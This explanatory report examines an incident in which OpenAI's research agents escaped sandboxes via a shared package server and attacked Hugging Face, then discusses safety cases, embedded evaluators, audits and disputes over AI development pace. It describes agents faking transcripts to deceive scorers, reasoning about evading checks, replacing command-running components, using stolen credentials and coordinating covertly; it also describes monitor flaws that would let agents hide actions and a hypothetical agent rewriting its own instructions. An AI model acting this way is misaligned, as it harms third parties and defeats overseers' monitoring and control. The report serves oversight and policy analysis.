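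### The evidence that survived

The investigators could reconstruct the incident mainly because they could compare two large sets of records. They took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely author for six more.

| Record | What it supplied | What was missing or doubtful |
|---|---|---|
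| Main message board | 1.2 million entries, which combined into the 70,000 messages and files | Messages sent through other channels. Agents also gained the power to alter the board by 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied it. |
| Transcripts | About 1,300 runs, with the agents' raw reasoning | Activity lost when sandboxes reset, and the ends of some runs. At least 96 transcripts contain faked results. |
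| Times | Approximate start and end of each run | Times of individual actions, which the investigators estimated from moments when an agent had seen a clock |
| The research model | Its past transcripts | The model itself, which OpenAI had locked away, so nobody could repeat the behaviour |

The agents faked the results while trying to deceive the scorer. They learned to make a transcript show one command while the system ran another. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but a more skilful fake would have been harder to find. The agents often reasoned about evading automatic checks but rarely about evading people.

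OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. These contained only about 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. The record became nearly complete when OpenAI supplied every transcript that mentioned the message board. An assessor who receives only the suspicious runs can therefore miss most of what a group did.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and could remove confidential information from the published text. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the removals they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They could not explain why many of the agents, including the main coordinators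 of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, so nobody knows how much further the group would have gone. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and to check whether the planned remedies would work. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

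### What a standard for agent groups would have to require

A standard based on this incident would first have to require that the isolation of agents be tested. OpenAI's design blocked direct internet access but left a shared server through which agents could reach both the internet and one another. An assessor could place a random phrase in one sandbox, ask an agent there to pass it on, and see whether an agent in another sandbox could find it. The test agents should be at least as capable as those in the evaluation, and the assessor should repeat the test after every change to the environment. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion and plans to have its own models attack its research systems regularly.

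Records would have to cover the whole group. Each agent needs a separate identity, because a log with only a shared login doesn't show which agent did what. The system should timestamp all actions with one clock, store the record where the agents can't reach it, and keep it when a sandbox resets. It also has to log the services that agents share. Somebody then has to search across runs, because a strange directory name on a package server looks like a mistake until thousands of them turn up from hundreds of sandboxes and it is clear that the agents are communicating.

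The third requirement is group-level trials, in which many agents run together in a well-contained environment. Some trials should include impossible tasks and a channel that the agents are not supposed to use. Each group counts as a single trial, so evaluators would need about 60 trials without such an attack to support a claim that fewer than 5% of groups would start one. With 1,200 agents per group, that would mean 72,000 agent runs. This is expensive, but OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July evaluation alone. Trials with smaller groups would cost less but might miss behaviour that appears only at full size.

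Group trials are still necessary when each agent behaves better. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses in its products can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during ExploitGym. Suppose the same measures reduce the chance that an agent starts a message board from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. Among 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one starts a board is still 86%, and the others only have to find it.

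Finally, a named authority must be able to stop the whole group. On 27 June, responders knew that agents were using the package server as a message board. When the server failed a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. On 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed between the first alert and the first attempts to stop the runs. During that time, agents took control of a machine outside their sandboxes.

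OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect worrying behaviour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. An hour would have been short enough in July, when about eleven and a half hours passed between the first disclosure of Hugging Face's files and the first command that agents ran on its servers. That margin helps only if the monitor detects the danger in time. OpenAI states that its current monitor would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved its detection methods after studying this incident, so the monitor's success on it is weak evidence that it would detect the next one.

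A stop order also has to reach everything the group has set up. By 12 July, the agents had programs running on Hugging Face's servers and on a rented machine belonging to a third party. Ending every run at OpenAI might not have stopped those programs. The authority therefore needs to be able to cancel credentials and contact outside companies immediately, as well as shut down its own machines.

### What an agent's credential proves

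The agents themselves had trouble verifying identity, because anyone could post under any name on the message board. On 13 July, one agent accidentally impersonated another. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. A valid signature proved that the sender held the same key as the agent that had first claimed the name, but not who that agent was, since nobody outside the board had vouched for it. At least one agent acted on a signed message, apparently without checking the signature.

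Official work on agent identity would supply the missing authority. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlines a possible project for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the project would make it possible to trace an action to the agent that performed it, and then to the person who gave the agent its permissions. The project would adapt existing methods such as OAuth, which lets an owner give a program limited access to a service without sharing a password, and OpenID Connect, which adds a signed statement of who has logged in.

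The paper is a draft from February 2026 and sets no requirements. It received more than 600 formal responses, according to the notice for a November conference session on NIST's next steps (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*).

Individual credentials would have helped OpenAI tell what each agent was doing on the package server. They would not have stopped the agents from leaving messages there, because the server already allowed every agent to create directories. At Hugging Face, the agents used real credentials that belonged to other people. Checking a credential of this kind confirms that the holder has the right key, but not whether the key was stolen.

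A change in the agent itself is harder to detect. Suppose a café chain uses an agent to order supplies. It holds a valid credential, may spend up to $10,000 a day, and is instructed to buy only from approved suppliers. One morning none of them has milk, so the agent adds a line to its own instructions allowing it to use any supplier when an item is out of stock. It then orders from a company that nobody has checked.

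| Scheme | What it proves to the supplier | Would it reveal the new instruction? |
|---|---|---|
| Signature with a self-made key, as on the message board | The sender holds the same key as before | No |
| Certificate that names the owner | The agent's key belongs to the café chain | No |
| Ordinary OAuth token | The café chain gave this program certain permissions | No, because the order is within the $10,000 limit |
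| Certificate for an approved version, checked once a year | The agent matched that version at the last check | Not until the next check |
| Fingerprint of the running agent, checked before every order | The agent matches the approved version now | Yes, if the fingerprint covers the instructions |

A fingerprint here is a short code calculated from the agent's files, and changing a single letter in them changes the code. It identifies the version as well as the owner, so a supplier or a registry could refuse an order from a version that nobody had approved. The first four schemes would accept the order. The café chain might still notice the order in its records later, particularly if they listed each supplier.

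The same distinction matters for other current efforts on agent identity, such as the W3C's Agent Trust Protocol group and China's agent-interconnection standard. How far someone can rely on a self-improving agent's credential depends on whether the issuer vouches for the agent's present instructions or only for its name and owner.

Even the strictest scheme in the table has weaknesses. The component that takes the fingerprint must be beyond the agent's control, or the agent could keep presenting the old code. This risk is realistic because the agents in July replaced part of the system that ran their commands. The developer also has to decide which files the fingerprint covers. If it covers the agent's memory, it will change after almost every task and the credential will keep failing, but leaving the memory out lets the agent write the rule about milk there unnoticed.

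A message can also change an agent's behaviour without changing its files. In July, agents arrived on the board with one task each and began taking assignments from other agents. Fingerprints of their weights and original instructions would have been the same before and after this change.

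## Safety cases and outside checks during AI development

In September 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI proposed that developers justify a training run before they start or continue it, ideally with a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that safety-critical industries have historically used safety cases to decide whether to deploy a system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers of the most advanced models should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy.

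### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "agents in this training run cannot reach the internet". The evidence for it might be a record of 500 attempts to reach the internet, all of which failed. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and its assumptions must be stated. Here, the assumption is that whoever made the attempts was at least as skilled as the agents. A developer divides a broad claim, such as "this run is safe enough to start", into narrower ones until each has its own evidence.

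Setting evidence out this way helps a critic find a missing step in the argument, though it does not make the evidence stronger. Before the July attack, anyone arguing that OpenAI's agents were isolated would have had to rule out indirect routes between them, and somebody might then have asked about the shared package server.

A static safety case describes one version of a system at one time. A dynamic safety case also states the conditions under which the developer must stop relying on each argument and revise it.

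Suppose a laboratory uses its current model, A, to help train a more capable successor, B. Model A writes some of the training tasks, grades B's answers and monitors B for attempts to escape its sandbox. The laboratory will allow the run only if it expects fewer than 0.1 unnoticed escapes.

| Claim | Evidence | The claim lapses if |
|---|---|---|
| A's tasks and grades do not teach B to cheat | People recheck 2,000 of A's grades | Someone finds that A itself cheats, or a new version of A takes over the grading |
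| At most 1% of B's escape attempts get out of the sandbox | A and early copies of B attack the sandbox | Someone finds a new way out, or B becomes better at hacking than the attackers were |
| A notices at least 95% of the attempts that get out | People plant fake escapes, and A catches them | A catches fewer than 95% in a weekly retest |

In small trial runs, B tried to escape in one task out of 10,000. Over a full run of a million tasks, the laboratory would expect 100 attempts, one of them successful. A would miss an escape 5% of the time, so the expected number of unnoticed escapes is 0.05, which is low enough for the run to start.

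Halfway through, an engineer discovers that B can reach the internet through a software server. If every attempt now succeeds, the remaining 50 would lead to an expected 2.5 unnoticed escapes. A static case would still show 0.05 until its next review. Under the dynamic case, the discovery voids the claim about the sandbox, and the run stops. The laboratory closes the route and repeats the attacks. It can keep its evidence about A's grades, which the discovery does not affect, so restarting takes less work than a complete reassessment.

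A dynamic case can still miss a change that nobody measures. B learned from A's grades, so it may have learned to misbehave in ways that A does not recognise. If A notices only 60% of B's real escapes but still catches 95% of the planted ones, the expected number of unnoticed escapes is 0.4, which is four times the limit. None of the conditions in the table would apply. The laboratory could reduce this risk by telling early copies of B to attempt escapes and using those attempts to test A.

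### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards good results. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation, covering alignment training, containment and monitoring, before any such run continues at the frontier of capability. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which makes the case for safety harder to establish than in aviation or nuclear power.

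The alignment part has to show that training does not reward bad behaviour. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would use AI agents and people to find faulty training tasks, and adjust graders to penalise models that exploit these tasks. They would also track whether a model recognises tests, and set thresholds that block a run. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, since a model could otherwise learn to write reasoning that looks harmless.

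To test containment, developers would repeatedly use checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, to attack their own sandboxes. They would also attack every service the model can reach, such as a cache of web pages. Developers would keep records of agents' actions in storage that nobody can overwrite. This would prevent later tampering, but it would not stop agents from recording false information, so the transcripts that agents faked in July would have been stored unchanged.

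The monitoring part calls for high recall, meaning the monitor catches a large share of misaligned actions. Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, adds that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time.

Someone outside the team that wrote the case would then look for flaws in it and write a dissent report, and the training team would have to respond. The head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist would review the case, and each could veto the run. Auditors would get enough access to check the evidence. Bu also describes a rule that makes the case dynamic by requiring developers to have a plan for immediately pausing every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the argument.

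Some of the guidelines deal with models that help train other models. ITHome's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, another Chinese news report, mentions that developers should be able to identify every later use of a misaligned model, including data it generated and answers it graded. In the example above, a laboratory that learned in week three that A cheats would need a record of those uses to know which parts of B's training to undo.

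OpenAI's guidelines do not cover deployment, either inside the company or to customers. Neither Bu nor The Indian Express reports how high the monitor's recall must be, how quickly staff must respond, or how much remaining risk is acceptable. Two developers could therefore follow the same guidelines and reach opposite decisions about the same run. OpenAI described the guidelines as initial and said it was working on a framework to codify them.

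In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers the list far better than current practice if OpenAI fully implements it, but he doubts that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about relying on a list of risks because it can leave out the one that matters. He would also count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. This would give assessors more data, because blocked attempts should be much more common than successful ones.

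By November, OpenAI had begun using safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists them among the company's new processes and acknowledges that the new requirements slow down releases. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release. No complete safety case appears to be public, so outsiders cannot check what evidence OpenAI accepted as sufficient.

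OpenAI's training pauses give some indication of how a dynamic safety case works. In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it studied model behaviour in smaller ones. In September, a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that teams of AI agents then attacked the repaired environment and found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on 1 October. This is how a dynamic case should work, since a discovery invalidated the claim about containment and OpenAI needed new evidence to replace it. However, the public learned of OpenAI's decisions without seeing the standard it applied.

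### How much of Anthropic's research its models lead

Even a sound safety case for one run gives little indication of how soon the next will begin, which depends partly on how much of the research AI does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up its own development, so the evidence has to come from inside AI companies.

In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic uses "leads" to mean level AL4 on its automation scale, at which Claude does the work under human supervision.

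Anthropic disclosed that its own models made the ratings. A constant bias cannot explain the rise. If the raters had wrongly credited Claude with leading 5% of the work that people led, the February figure would have been about 5% even if Claude had led nothing. A bias that changed during those six months is harder to rule out. Newer models might rate more generously than older ones, or Claude might write more of the records the raters read and give its own part more prominence. Anthropic could check for this by having people rate a random sample of tasks from both months without knowing which month each came from.

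Even if Claude instantly finished the 26% of the work it leads, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast, because the other 74% would take as long as before. To double the speed this way, Claude would have to lead half the work and finish it instantly. In practice, other steps limit the speedup. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic because Claude now generates so much code.

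This helps explain how the 26% can be true even though the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report released with the model in September, found no sustained doubling of research speed due to AI. The calculation is only a rough guide, because Claude also helps with work it does not lead.

METR's October estimate that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast as before is also consistent with the card. Models can improve faster because a company buys more computing power, even if its researchers work no faster. But if a rule required action once progress had doubled in speed, METR's estimate would be too uncertain to show whether Anthropic had reached that point.

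In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose several other metrics, including the share of research spending that goes to capital. If AI replaces researchers' work, a company should spend relatively more on computing and less on salaries. An accountant could check this share without relying on a model's ratings, although it might also rise because the company bought more computers for unrelated reasons. Chan and colleagues also want to track whether human oversight keeps pace with automated research, which Claude's share of the work does not measure.

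### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Outsiders have begun to examine some of this evidence inside AI companies. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a pilot review of its monitoring from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The two researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. They also found a potential way for OpenAI's coding agents to bypass security restrictions.

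These findings are the best evidence so far that such access is useful. In a safety case, a test showing that a monitor catches 95% of planted misbehaviour would mean little if an agent could avoid being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators could not disclose on their own what it had removed.

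In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The company signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out many of the terms.

| Assessor | What it can examine | How long or how often | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Four months | Two reports, after redactions |
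| METR | Checkpoints, records of behaviour and monitoring data from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run in the first phase, with a broader review of monitoring under discussion | Findings, after redactions |
| Transluce | Alignment tests, their results and safety case documents | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
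| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | No stated length | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's assignment comes closest to testing a safety case. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. In an improvement on the summer pilot, OpenAI may not redact a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

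Access to staff is more restricted. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). No assessor can read the company's internal messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, argues that talking with employees helps evaluators find their blind spots. The July incident supports her point, because OpenAI's first selection of transcripts left out most of the attack, and assessors cannot ask for missing evidence until they learn that it exists.

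OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher OpenAI had recently fired, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, so he knew how such access had worked, but he was also in a dispute with the company.

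As Mowshowitz points out, none of the four assignments involves checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. They are also temporary. Six weeks of access can reveal a flaw in current tests, but the result applies only to the models and safeguards in use during those weeks.

### Annual audits and a voluntary accord

Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, so companies will not be able to choose whether to be audited. The annual schedule is a weakness for systems that change quickly. A change made at a random time of year would wait six months on average for the next audit. At the rate Anthropic trained new models between July and October 2026, a company could train roughly ten in succession between audits. An annual audit would be better suited to checking whether a company kept its records, paused when its own rules required it to and reported incidents, because an auditor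 can establish these things afterwards. It could not replace checking during a run whether a condition for stopping it has been met.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported that month. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord. An auditor under such an arrangement might see a great deal, but the company could later restrict or end that access.

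Outside assessors also need to earn trust. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends standards of competence, public registers of qualified assessors, channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and penalties for misconduct. Without these measures, a developer could look for a lenient assessor, and the public would have difficulty telling that assessor from a rigorous one.

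### The dispute over pace

Every check described so far takes time, and developers compete on speed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, addressed this tension in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". According to the news agency ANI, he proposed embedded outside evaluators, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, but the other two steps depend on rivals and governments.

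In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In June, Anthropic defended the reasoning behind such a condition, arguing that a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads, The Next Web reports. It called for a verifiable mechanism through which laboratories in several countries could slow down together.

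The argument is plausible for a long pause, but it also gives every company a reason to wait for the others. Companies have shown that they can delay some work on their own. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September at what it called a competitive cost. According to the Greek news site InfoCom, which cites TechCrunch, Anthropic postponed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to safety incidents. Short delays like these are easier to bear than an open-ended pause and may be long enough to repair a sandbox or test a monitor.

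The US administration refuses to slow AI development. Trump vowed in September never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and the investor David Sacks are among those who resist a slowdown and argue that the industry needs no new laws to make its technology safe, according to *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* in The Indian Express. Without government support, a general slowdown would depend on agreements between competitors.

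OpenAI proposed a basis for such an agreement on 30 November. According to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026), developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first, they would have to show that they can still reliably monitor their models. OpenAI suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text.

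Perplexity takes little compute to measure and does not depend on tasks that a model might refuse or cheat at. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are difficult to compare between laboratories and do not reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning. Two versions of a model could have the same perplexity even if one had learned to reason much better. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published values, because these come from its internal code. OpenAI did not specify how anyone would enforce the thresholds.

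Even people who want outside checks disagree about who should write the standards. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published in February 2026, Dean Ball doubted that policymakers could design effective standards at the time and thought that trying would probably make safety practices worse. He argued that the technology was moving too quickly and that more advanced AI would change both what standards could achieve and what people wanted from them.

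Ball favours having private auditors check developers, under public oversight, rather than simply trusting them. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to document catastrophic risks, including those from using models internally, but neither law provides a way to proactively verify that developers follow their own plans. Ball compares this with requiring Walmart to report its income without letting anyone audit the accounts. He notes that financial audits cost public companies less than 0.10% of revenue on average.

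The comparison with financial auditing supports checking whether a company keeps its promises. It is less helpful for deciding whether the promises are good enough, because financial auditors apply existing accounting principles and AI auditors have no equivalent. Without one, a developer with a vague safety plan could pass an audit more easily than one with strict limits. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google plan to form a standards body by early 2027. That body could supply the missing principles, but the companies would then be writing the rules for their own audits.

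In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), Jake Taylor objects for that reason to a similar proposal by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. Taylor, who helped establish the US government's AI safety effort in 2023, wants the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to publish some of its tests of frontier models. Engineers would build the tests alongside the teams developing the models, much as chip makers measure a wafer after each step instead of only at the end. Government agencies could then limit their purchases to systems with evidence from those tests. Taylor has a commercial interest as chief executive of Axiomatic AI, since such a purchasing rule could increase demand for verified systems.

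Taylor cites cryptography to answer the objection that public tests show attackers what to evade, arguing that engineers trust cryptographic algorithms because anyone can examine them. But a public cipher still depends on a secret key. If a test's questions were public, developers could train on them, and a model could learn to recognise them. The centre could publish its methods and scoring rules, draw new questions for each evaluation, and release the old ones afterwards so that outsiders could check the results.
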